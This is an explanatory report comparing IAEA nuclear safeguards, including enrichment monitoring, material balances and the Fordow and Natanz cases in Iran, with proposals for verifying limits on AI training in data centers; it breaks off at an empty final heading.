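# Telling weapons-relevant from civilian activity in nuclear facilities and AI data centers

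## What are inspectors trying to tell apart?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to check that nuclear material declared for peaceful use stays in peaceful use. They are needed because equipment used for nuclear power can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that the agency applies safeguards in 192 states. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

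Researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. Governments that agreed to restrict the training of the most powerful AI models would want to know whether the others were complying. But this training happens in data centers full of specialized chips, which also do a great deal of ordinary commercial work. AI inspectors would therefore have much the same job as nuclear inspectors, working out whether a facility with a legitimate purpose is also serving a forbidden one.

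### How a power program makes bomb material

Reactors and nuclear bombs both get their energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction continues depends on the isotope, meaning the variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines fissile isotopes as those that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the important ones here. Uranium-238 is not fissile, because only fast neutrons can split it.

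Natural uranium is about 99.3% U-238 and 0.7% U-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% U-235, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. This percentage is called the enrichment level, and plants usually raise it with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, so the slightly heavier molecules containing U-238 drift toward the wall and the gas near the middle becomes a little richer in U-235. Because one centrifuge adds so little, plants connect many of them into a cascade, where each stage enriches the output of the one before.

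Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% for reactor fuel can also enrich it further if an operator feeds the uranium back in or rearranges the cascades. An article republished by Georgia Tech reports that in April 2021 IAEA inspectors verified that Iran was feeding uranium into centrifuges to take it from 5% to 60%. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20% as "low enriched" and uranium at 20% or above as "high enriched". High enriched uranium counts as direct-use material, which a state could put into a weapon without enriching it further. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level with monitors on the process equipment and by analyzing samples.

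Unlike uranium, plutonium barely exists in nature, but reactors make it. When a U-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it decays twice and becomes plutonium-239. Fuel enriched to 3–5% is still at least 95% U-238, and a running reactor exposes it to neutrons, so every uranium-fueled power reactor makes plutonium whether or not anyone wants it. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess for civilian purposes, to turn the plutonium into new reactor fuel.

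So neither a centrifuge hall nor a pond of spent fuel containing plutonium is evidence of a weapons program. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars its non-nuclear-weapon states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also preserves their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. An enrichment plant is therefore lawful, and inspectors have to judge how it is used.

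### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors start with what the state reports. A declared facility is a reactor, enrichment plant, store or similar site that the state has reported to the IAEA, along with its design and an account of the nuclear material inside. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location.

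The IAEA's threshold for how large a loss matters is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in high enriched uranium. The uranium figure counts only the U-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on the enrichment level. It is about 28 kg at 90% enrichment and about 42 kg at 60%. The IAEA warns against reading significant quantities as critical masses, because they allow for the material that a bomb-maker would lose during processing.

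How quickly inspectors should detect missing material depends on its form. For each form, the IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested its processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the device. The IAEA uses these estimates to set timeliness goals, which are the target times for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives three such goals.

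| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg U-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks in most other forms | One month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg U-235 (or 10 t natural, 20 t depleted) | 3–12 months | One year |

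The last two columns match only loosely. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could shape diverted uranium metal into components in 7 to 10 days, well under the one-month detection goal. A monthly check therefore gives prompt detection but doesn't guarantee it before the components are made. The goals can also be longer in states where the IAEA has concluded that no undeclared material or activity exists. The agency still uses the one-month figure, and cited it to Iran in July 2025 when it wrote that verification of the country's high enriched uranium was overdue. The longest conversion time, 3–12 months, includes the further processing, such as enrichment, that low enriched or natural uranium needs before it can go into a weapon. Breakout time is a separate measure of the time between deciding to break the limits and having enough of the prohibited material.

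Safeguards agreements are legally binding, but that does not guarantee inspectors access. When Iran passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the IAEA, the agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In June 2026, the Director General told the agency's board that all field verification in Iran had stopped in February because of the military conflict, and that inspectors had since returned to one site, the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

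### What runs in an AI data center

The chips in an AI data center are processors built to do one sort of arithmetic very fast, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The biggest jobs are far too large for one chip, so operators connect thousands of chips with a fast network to form a cluster that can work on a single problem. The computing job a set of chips is running is called its workload.

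A current AI model is a long chain of such multiplications between an input and stored numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Training is the computing that changes the weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output, calculate backward through the chain how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this with further batches, for weeks or months in a large run. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce an output from an input, such as a chatbot's answer to a customer's question, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

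Two common kinds of work blur this division. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialized set of data, as when a company adapts a model to its own documents. It changes the model's weights, so it is training, but it may need only a tiny fraction of the original computing. The second is small experiments, which are brief training runs that test a design or a mixture of data before a more expensive run. Inference, fine-tuning, small experiments and frontier training runs (those among the largest of their time) can all take place on the same machines, and the operator switches between them by loading different software.

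No one has yet settled which of these an agreement would forbid. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a possible rule under which an independent safety auditor would have to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance, such as those above a set amount of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only workloads that occupy thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude most fine-tuning and experiments. Such proposals usually set the limit as a total number of operations, which would have to change as training methods changed.

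The means of checking are just as unsettled. No international agreement gives an outside body the right to enter a data center and determine what its chips are doing. So far there are only proposals and prototypes. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs, but they say many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested. They expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances substantially.

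The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sounds more optimistic when it lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. But it reports no consensus on hardware-based checks for use between states. Expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Much of the difference between these positions depends on whether the operator can be trusted. An operator who wants to prove what its chips did can hand over records and let auditors in, but a state determined to cheat can do the same and falsify what the auditors find.

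### Missed violations and false alarms

In statistical terms, the verifier (the outside party that checks) is testing a hypothesis. It starts by assuming the operator has told the truth and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. It can err by raising a false alarm over permitted activity or by missing a violation.

The IAEA uses explicit figures for both errors. When it checks material accounts, it generally sets the chance of a false alarm low, for example at 1%, because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy. It commonly plans for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, which leaves an 80%, 50% or 10% chance of a miss.

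These choices translate directly into work. If *N* is the number of items in a store, *β* the chance of a miss that the inspectors will tolerate, and *D* the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity, the IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up.

In a hypothetical store of 100 drums, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a diverter who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. Inspectors must check 44 drums for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, 16 for a 50% chance, and only six for a 20% chance. These figures assume that inspectors never mistake an empty drum for a full one, which is reasonable. A cleverer diverter would take 80 grams from every drum. It would then hardly matter which drums the inspectors check, and detection would depend on whether their instruments can measure a 4% shortfall.

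With a given instrument and amount of data, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A verifier who raises an alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent operators. Reducing both errors at once requires better measurements or more of them.

This problem is worse for AI because a large data center can run so many jobs. If a monitor checked 10,000 permitted jobs a day with the same 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 100 of them daily. If real violations happened once a year, practically every alarm would be false. Even a test that did extremely well in the laboratory could therefore be close to useless here unless the verifier had a slower, more accurate second check to sort through the alarms.

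### Kind, amount and concealment

To judge whether a facility is keeping to the rules, inspectors need to establish what kind of activity is taking place, how much of it has occurred, and whether any of it is hidden elsewhere. These questions call for different evidence, and a good answer to one may provide little information about the others.

Inspectors at a centrifuge plant need to know whether it is enriching uranium only to the level used in reactor fuel or higher. They also have to account for how much material there is, because an operator can enrich to the declared 5% and still divert a significant quantity of the product to a secret program. The IAEA's surprise visits to the cascade halls of such plants are meant to detect both the diversion of one significant quantity and the production of one at a higher enrichment level than the operator declared.

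For AI, the amount matters even more. Fine-tuning jobs and frontier training runs are both training, so a verifier who could perfectly tell training from inference would still need to know how many operations a job used to determine whether anyone had broken a rule. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of confirming that declared workloads were what the operator claimed from the task of accounting for all the computing in known data centers. They also include a search for hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips.

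The worst failures of nuclear inspection have come from concealment. Baker finds that the IAEA's earlier system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. All the weapons programs involved were exposed or ended before they produced a bomb. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

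In many states, the IAEA has not established that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024, it drew conclusions of differing strength for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 61 others, it reached this conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Another 31 states, which had no Additional Protocol in force, also received the narrower finding.

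## How is weapons-grade enrichment told from reactor-fuel enrichment?

A centrifuge looks the same from outside whether the gas in it is natural uranium or nearly bomb-grade. Nobody can judge the enrichment level of a whole cascade by eye either, because the machines are physically identical, according to *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors. Inspectors therefore measure the uranium itself and check the pipes that carry it.

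### What the piping allows

Each centrifuge takes in uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which plants use because it turns to gas easily, and splits it into a slightly enriched stream and a slightly depleted one. The separation factor is the ratio of U-235 to U-238 in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the depleted stream. In Whitaker's example the factor is 1.5, so a centrifuge fed natural uranium, which is 0.71% U-235, produces one stream at 0.87% and another at 0.58%.

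Centrifuges working in parallel on the same step form a stage. Each stage passes its enriched stream up to the next stage and its depleted stream back down to the one before. Natural uranium enters partway up, the product leaves at the top, and the waste, known as tails, leaves at the bottom. Whitaker's cascade needs 11 stages to make a product of 2.87% U-235 and tails of 0.259%. It has 7,896 centrifuges, with 1,405 in the stage where the natural uranium enters and 102 in the top stage, because the amount of material to process falls as the U-235 becomes more concentrated.

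The number of stages in a cascade limits how much it can enrich uranium in one pass. Seven of the 11 stages do the enriching, and by the same formula, enriching natural uranium to 90% would take about 36. An operator with cascades built for reactor fuel would therefore have to feed the product back in or connect cascades in series.

Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) calculated in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that, with cascades connected in series, one designed to turn natural uranium into 5.05% product would make 33.6% if fed that product, and a third cascade would take the 33.6% to 94%. Only about one kilogram in 11 comes out as product at each step, so nine cascades at the middle level could supply one at the top. The operator would need new connections between the cascades and new stations for feeding and withdrawing gas. Centrifuges hold so little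 gas that a cascade settles into a new steady state in about an hour, by Whitaker's figures. Goldston and colleagues expect the plumbing to take much longer, and inspectors could find it before any weapons-grade uranium exists.

### Measuring the enrichment level

U-235 emits gamma rays of about 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), which a detector can distinguish from other radiation. Inspectors can hold a portable detector against a full cylinder and get a reading on the spot. Solid UF6 absorbs so much of its own radiation that the detector measures only the layer nearest the wall. The count therefore depends on the enrichment level and hardly at all on how much uranium the cylinder holds, but it gives no information about material deeper inside.

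For exact figures, inspectors weigh cylinders and send samples to a laboratory. *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) lists the errors to expect when inspectors use standard equipment. Each cell below gives the random error, which averages out over many measurements, and then the systematic error, which does not, both as percentages of the measured value.

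| Measurement | Feed | Product | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, portable gamma detector | 10 / 8 | 4 / 2 | 20 / 15 |
| Enrichment, laboratory analysis | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Even the least accurate of these methods can distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material. A 4% error on uranium enriched to 5% is 0.2 percentage points, and weapons-grade uranium is 85 points higher. The more accurate methods are for tracking how much uranium has gone where.

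Measuring enrichment accurately in a laboratory takes time. UF6 can settle in layers as it solidifies, so the operator first heats the cylinder until its contents are liquid and well mixed, which takes about eight hours for a standard product cylinder and 12 for a larger feed cylinder. Someone then draws a small sample, freezes it and ships it. Boyer and colleagues warn that shipping and analysis can take months. Weighing is immediate, and the scales can detect a 1 kg difference in a 14-tonne load, but weight alone doesn't reveal enrichment. Neither method works on a cylinder that the operator hides.

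Gas flowing through a pipe is harder to measure than a full cylinder, because it is too thin to absorb much of its own radiation. As the U.S. Department of Energy explains, the gamma count then depends on both the enrichment level and the amount of gas in the pipe. The online enrichment monitor, an instrument that US national laboratories developed for the IAEA, separates the two by measuring the gas's pressure and temperature as well. To a good approximation,

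*E* = *k* × (*C* − *B*) × *T* / *P*

where *E* is the enrichment level, *C* the count rate at 186 keV, *B* the part of that count that comes from outside the gas, *T* the absolute temperature, *P* the pressure and *k* a constant fixed by calibration. If the pressure doubles and the count from the gas doubles with it, the enrichment has not changed. If the count doubles at constant pressure and temperature, it has doubled.

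The difficult term is *B*, because uranium slowly builds up on the inside of the pipe and emits the same gamma rays as the gas. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* addresses this problem with several detectors. The current monitor estimates the deposit by tracking how the count changes with gas pressure and extrapolating to an empty pipe.

Goldston and colleagues put the monitor's accuracy at a few percent. The monitor runs continuously without an inspector and sits outside the cascade hall, on the large header pipes that collect gas from many cascades or distribute it to them. It would therefore quickly detect even a small rise in enrichment toward weapons grade in a monitored pipe. But it doesn't measure how fast the gas is flowing, and it can't detect anything in a pipe the operator has added elsewhere.

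Swipe sampling can detect some of what the monitors miss. When a little UF6 escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles of uranyl fluoride, which settle on nearby surfaces. Inspectors wipe those surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the enrichment of individual particles. According to the Georgia Tech article, a particle smaller than a speck of dust is enough for this measurement, and results take days or weeks. The IAEA has used the method since 1996 to look for enrichment above the declared level.

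Uranium particles keep their enrichment level for far longer than inspectors need, so the most enriched particle on a swipe shows that the plant has reached at least that level, unless the particle arrived on second-hand equipment. An operator would have to clean every surface perfectly to remove the evidence. However, one particle doesn't reveal how much uranium the plant made at that level or when. Swipes can't expose an operator who steals uranium at the declared level. They also wouldn't give early warning of a rearranged cascade, because any gas that escaped during the work would still be at the permitted enrichment.

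All of these methods work because enrichment is a physical property of the product. The operator's intentions and paperwork don't affect it, and a sample drawn today will give the same result next year. Inspectors can also measure enrichment without relying on the operator's word. For example, they often use the operator's scales, but first test them with certified weights that the IAEA keeps at the plant under its own seal. An operator can't disguise highly enriched uranium, so hiding it requires keeping inspectors away from the uranium or the pipe it flows through.

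### Checking the pipes without learning the designs

Inspectors begin by checking that the plant matches the design the state has declared, a process called design information verification. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) explains that this can start before construction and continues for the life of the plant. Inspectors trace the pipes, identify every valve and flange where someone could add or remove gas, and estimate how much the plant could produce. Flexible piping, which lets operators switch easily between products, makes this harder because inspectors have more possible arrangements to check. Operators can also change the plant soon after inspectors leave, which would make the verified design out of date.

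Inspectors need to enter the cascade halls at short notice to catch later changes. Operators resisted this because the halls contain valuable centrifuge technology, whose designs would also help anyone trying to build a secret enrichment plant. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements over access and other basic issues had held up a standard approach for more than a decade.

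The project that settled the matter began in November 1980 and brought together six holders of centrifuge technology, the IAEA, and Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate). *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that after two and a half years the participants chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", which let inspectors enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times. The talks were often bitter. Walker found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch, their partners in a joint enrichment venture, would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

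The compromise was possible because the evidence of misuse and the commercial secrets are in different places. Centrifuge designers want to protect the rotor and its bearings, which are inside the casing. Inspectors look for added feed or withdrawal points, new pipes leading out of the hall, and changes in how the cascades are connected, all of which are visible from outside the machines. Plants can therefore set fixed inspection routes that keep sensitive equipment out of view but leave the relevant pipes visible. The IAEA accepts curtains or covers only where the route alone would not protect the secrets well enough. During these visits, inspectors can also take gamma readings on the header pipes and, in some cases, collect swipes.

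The IAEA makes unannounced inspections at random times, several times a year. If inspectors visited on six random days a year and an operator rearranged the cascades for 30 days, the chance that at least one visit fell in that period would be about 40%. Twelve visits would raise it to 64%. Frequent visits can be much more effective. One in January 2023 revealed an undeclared change at Iran's Fordow plant only five days after it was made, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

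Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An inspector can seal a cylinder after weighing and measuring it, and doesn't need to measure it again if the seal is intact at the next visit. Cameras watch places such as the stations where workers connect cylinders, and some send their images straight to the IAEA. These devices preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material has been and what has happened to it, but they don't measure enrichment. They can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a crane parked in front of a camera. Boyer and colleagues point out that plants may store a whole year's uranium samples in sealed cabinets, so one accidentally broken seal could cast doubt on the entire batch.

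### Balancing the uranium

Because a plant that never exceeds 5% can still supply a secret program, inspectors check amounts as well as levels. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, apart from small deposits in its equipment, so both the total uranium and the U-235 must balance:

*F* = *P* + *W*

*F* × *x*<sub>F</sub> = *P* × *x*<sub>P</sub> + *W* × *x*<sub>W</sub>

Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the amounts of uranium in the feed, product and tails (waste), and each *x* is the fraction of that stream that is U-235. Whitaker's cascade gives these daily figures:

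| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Enrichment level | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 463 | 0.71% | 3.29 |
| Product | 80 | 2.87% | 2.30 |
| Tails | 383 | 0.259% | 0.99 |

Suppose the operator secretly keeps 7.2 kg of the product each day. Over a year, that adds up to about 75 kg of U-235, one significant quantity of low enriched uranium. The recorded output is then 7.2 kg of uranium short each day. The operator could claim that the missing uranium went into the tails, but tails contain much less U-235 than product does, so the second equation would still fail. To make both equations work, the operator would have to declare 390.2 kg of tails at 0.307%.

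Inspectors could catch this lie by weighing the tails cylinders or measuring their enrichment. The cylinders would weigh nearly 2% less than declared, which a scale accurate to 0.05% would easily detect. The declared enrichment would be 19% too high. A single reading from a portable gamma detector could easily miss that, since its random error on tails is 20%, but laboratory analysis of a sample would detect it. Whitaker notes that operators usually don't sample their tails, because the cylinders stay on site.

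At least once a year, the operator and the IAEA draw up a full balance. They take the stock at the start, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. The result is the material unaccounted for, which is almost never zero because every measurement has error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% at an enrichment plant. Whitaker's cascade receives about 1,200 kg of U-235 a year, so the standard error would be about 2.4 kg and a loss of 75 kg would be unmistakable.

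Commercial plants are much larger than Whitaker's cascade. For one with about 60 times its capacity, Boyer and colleagues calculated a standard error of 152 kg of U-235, or about two significant quantities. The IAEA sets its alarm for diversion at three standard errors to avoid false accusations, so an operator would have to take about 456 kg, or six significant quantities, before the balance alone had a 50% chance of revealing it. Better instruments would reduce the error, but it grows with the amount of uranium passing through the plant, while the significant quantity stays the same.

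Even a perfect material balance would miss an operator who brought in undeclared uranium and secretly removed all of its product and tails. Boyer and colleagues note that the Hexapartite approach did not address this possibility. The IAEA has since introduced an electronic "mailbox", in which the operator records each cylinder movement soon after it happens and cannot later change the entry. The operator then keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for a set time, in case inspectors arrive at short notice to check it. At a large plant, a 50% chance of detection could take 30 to 40 short-notice inspections a year, which Boyer and colleagues consider almost the same as having an inspector live there.

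Continuous monitoring could replace many of those visits. Load cells, which are weighing sensors under the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations, would show how much uranium enters and leaves each part of the plant. Inspectors could combine these weights with readings from the online enrichment monitor to calculate a balance in near real time. But the load cells belong to the operator, so the IAEA would need a way to confirm their readings. In 2009, officials of the enrichment company Urenco also objected that the data could reveal commercial secrets.

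Goldston and colleagues describe an easier way around the monitors. An operator could announce that part of the plant was closed for maintenance, then rearrange its cascades while the monitored pipes were empty. If genuine closures were common, the IAEA could hardly inspect every one. The researchers suggest putting remotely monitored seals on the ports needed for the new piping, and using detectors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when escaping UF6 meets moist air. Any such system would need an extremely low false-alarm rate, because each alarm might require an urgent and expensive inspection.

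## How were enrichment changes at Natanz and Fordow detected, and what happened when inspections stopped?

The IAEA has used most of these methods in Iran, an operator it had reason to doubt. Iran's main centrifuge plants were a large underground plant and a smaller pilot plant at Natanz, and a plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Inspectors monitored enrichment at both sites closely until June 2025 and have not returned.

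### The limits and monitoring of the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on both sites in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. These were its main limits on enrichment:

| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of uranium | Up to 3.67%, for 15 years | None for 15 years |
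| Centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest type (IR-1), for 10 years | 1,044 IR-1s, none of them enriching uranium |
| Uranium on site | Within a national limit of 300 kg | None for 15 years |

The 300 kg limit applied to the weight of UF6, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, that is only about 7 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Even if Iran had enriched the whole stock to weapons grade, it would not have had enough for a bomb. The ban on uranium at Fordow was simpler to check than an enrichment limit would have been, because uranium of any enrichment level there would have broken the deal, apart from traces left by earlier work.

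The deal also gave inspectors much more to look at than an ordinary safeguards agreement does:

- access to Natanz and Fordow as often as every day, if the IAEA asked for it;
- online enrichment monitors and electronic seals;
- continuous surveillance of the places and equipment used to make centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows (the flexible joints in a rotor);
- monitoring of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for making UF6;
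- the Additional Protocol, and a rule called modified Code 3.1, under which a state sends the IAEA design information for a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

Several of these measures applied mainly outside Natanz and Fordow. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium, so monitoring their production would make it harder for Iran to divert either unnoticed. According to the IAEA, verifying Iran's commitments under the deal and applying the Additional Protocol in Iran would cost about €10.4 million a year at 2025 prices.

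President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its own commitments step by step, mostly openly. It told the IAEA at the end of December 2020 that it would enrich uranium to 20% at Fordow, and inspectors confirmed within days that it had started. Iran also wrote to the agency before moving to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant in April 2021. In both cases, inspectors learned of the change from Iran and then confirmed it with instruments and samples.

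Neither step broke Iran's safeguards agreement, which sets no maximum enrichment level but requires Iran to declare what its plants do and let inspectors check. Iran followed that procedure in November 2022 when it extended 60% enrichment to Fordow. It described the new arrangement in a design information questionnaire, the form on which a state tells the IAEA how a facility is built and run. Two connected cascades, each with 166 of the more advanced IR-6 centrifuges, would take in uranium enriched to up to 5% and enrich it to as much as 60%. The IAEA verified on 22 November that the cascades were operating this way.

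### An undeclared change at Fordow

IAEA inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow on 16 January 2023. After their inspection that day, Iran changed how the two cascades were connected. When inspectors returned unannounced on 21 January, they found an arrangement that the IAEA called "substantially different" from the declared one. Iran then told them when it had made the change.

Both the feed and the product were still at their declared enrichment levels, so an instrument that measured only those two streams would not have detected the change. Inspectors found it because they could enter the plant and compare the connections with the declared design. One of the cascades was already easier to rearrange than most because Iran had modified its sub-headers, the smaller pipes that carry gas within a cascade.

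If inspections followed a fixed schedule, the best time to make a forbidden change would be just after one ended, when the next was furthest away. Random inspections remove most of that advantage because inspectors might return the next day.

On 23 January the IAEA wrote to Iran that failing to declare the change beforehand was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The agency needs notice so it can adjust its measures before a plant starts running differently. On 25 January inspectors examined the design again, and Iran gave them an updated questionnaire that matched the new connections.

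Iran's atomic energy organization publicly rejected the finding and said an inspector had misunderstood the arrangement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the record, because Iran had itself given the date of the switch and revised the questionnaire only after inspectors had found the change.

The IAEA had already told Iran in November 2022 that it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively. By 1 February 2023 it had done so, though it was still discussing some other measures with Iran. After visiting Tehran in March, Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspections at Fordow would increase by 50%.

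### The 83.7% particles

Inspectors had also taken swipe samples at Fordow on 22 January, the day after they found the new connections. The laboratory found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, far above the declared 60% and close to weapons grade. The IAEA reported the result to its board at the end of February.

Iran said that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60% production in November 2022, or while workers were replacing a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible. If the feed stops while the centrifuges keep spinning, the gas inside continues to separate, and the small amount at the top of the cascade can become more enriched than the normal product. In May 2023 the agency reported that Iran's information was not inconsistent with this explanation and that the agency had no further questions at that stage.

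The samples proved that some uranium had reached 83.7%, but a few particles are far less than a significant quantity, which at that level is roughly 30 kg of uranium. To produce that much, Iran would have had to collect it somewhere and explain the missing U-235 in its accounts. The IAEA's 2025 estimate of Iran's stock lists no uranium above 60%.

Swipe samples don't show when the particles were produced, so they could not link the high enrichment to the new connections. Iran may have been testing how easily it could go beyond 60%, or its operators may have run the plant carelessly and neglected the paperwork. The physical evidence fits both accounts. The switch took place on the day of an inspection, which is somewhat suspicious, but operators also have ordinary reasons to wait until visitors have left before working on the pipes.

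Article 45 requires notice of a change whatever the reason for it, and inspectors had established that Iran gave none, so the IAEA could reach its legal finding without determining Iran's intent. A rule against preparing to make weapons-grade uranium would have been far harder to enforce on this evidence.

### What inspectors lost before the strikes

By the January 2023 inspection, monitoring was already much weaker than under the 2015 deal. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments under the deal, along with the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow under the ordinary safeguards agreement, but they lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges and to information about ore concentrate.

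For more than a year, some of the IAEA's cameras continued to record. Iran kept the footage and said it would hand it over only if the parties revived the deal, so inspectors might still have been able to fill the gap later. In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment installed under the deal, including the online enrichment monitors.

The IAEA has concluded that it will never be able to restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. Inspectors who later visited a workshop could count the centrifuges there that day, but they could not determine how many Iran had made in the meantime and moved elsewhere, because they have no complete production record to compare with a new count.

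The agency could still count the machines in the declared plants. Just before the June 2025 strikes, those plants contained 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges, over three times the number the deal had allowed at Natanz and Fordow combined. The count would not have included any centrifuges sent directly to a secret plant.

Iran's decision to stop applying modified Code 3.1 also shortened the warning inspectors would get of a new plant. The older version of the rule requires design information only 180 days before a facility is due to receive nuclear material. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot return to the older version on its own. On 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it the next day.

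### The June 2025 strikes and the missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the visit to Isfahan never took place. The United States joined on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. Inspectors had last entered the large plant at Natanz on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

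On the first day of the strikes, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA in a letter that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. By September the IAEA had received no accounting reports for the period since the strikes began, so it could not determine whether Iran had moved anything.

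Its last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is for 13 June 2025:

| Enrichment level | Uranium (kg) | Change since May 2025 estimate (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 |
| Other chemical forms, various levels | 834.4 | None known |

The total, 9,874.9 kg, was almost 49 times the limit in the 2015 deal. The 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% matters most, because it contains about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. These amounts don't measure how quickly Iran could have enriched the material further.

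The estimate is fairly reliable. It combines Iran's declarations, inspections up to 12 June and the plants' past production rate. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The remaining 8 kg contains less than 5 kg of U-235, so even a large error there would be well below one significant quantity. Almost all the uncertainty is about where the uranium went after 13 June and whether it survived.

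If inspectors return, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium they find, which gives them a better chance of recovering the uranium record than the centrifuge record. But a shortfall would be hard to interpret because the bombing may have broken or buried cylinders. Missing uranium would therefore be weaker evidence of diversion than at an undamaged plant. The longer the uranium goes unchecked, the more opportunities Iran has to move it, and the harder it becomes to rule out that Iran diverted some of it.

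### Watching from outside

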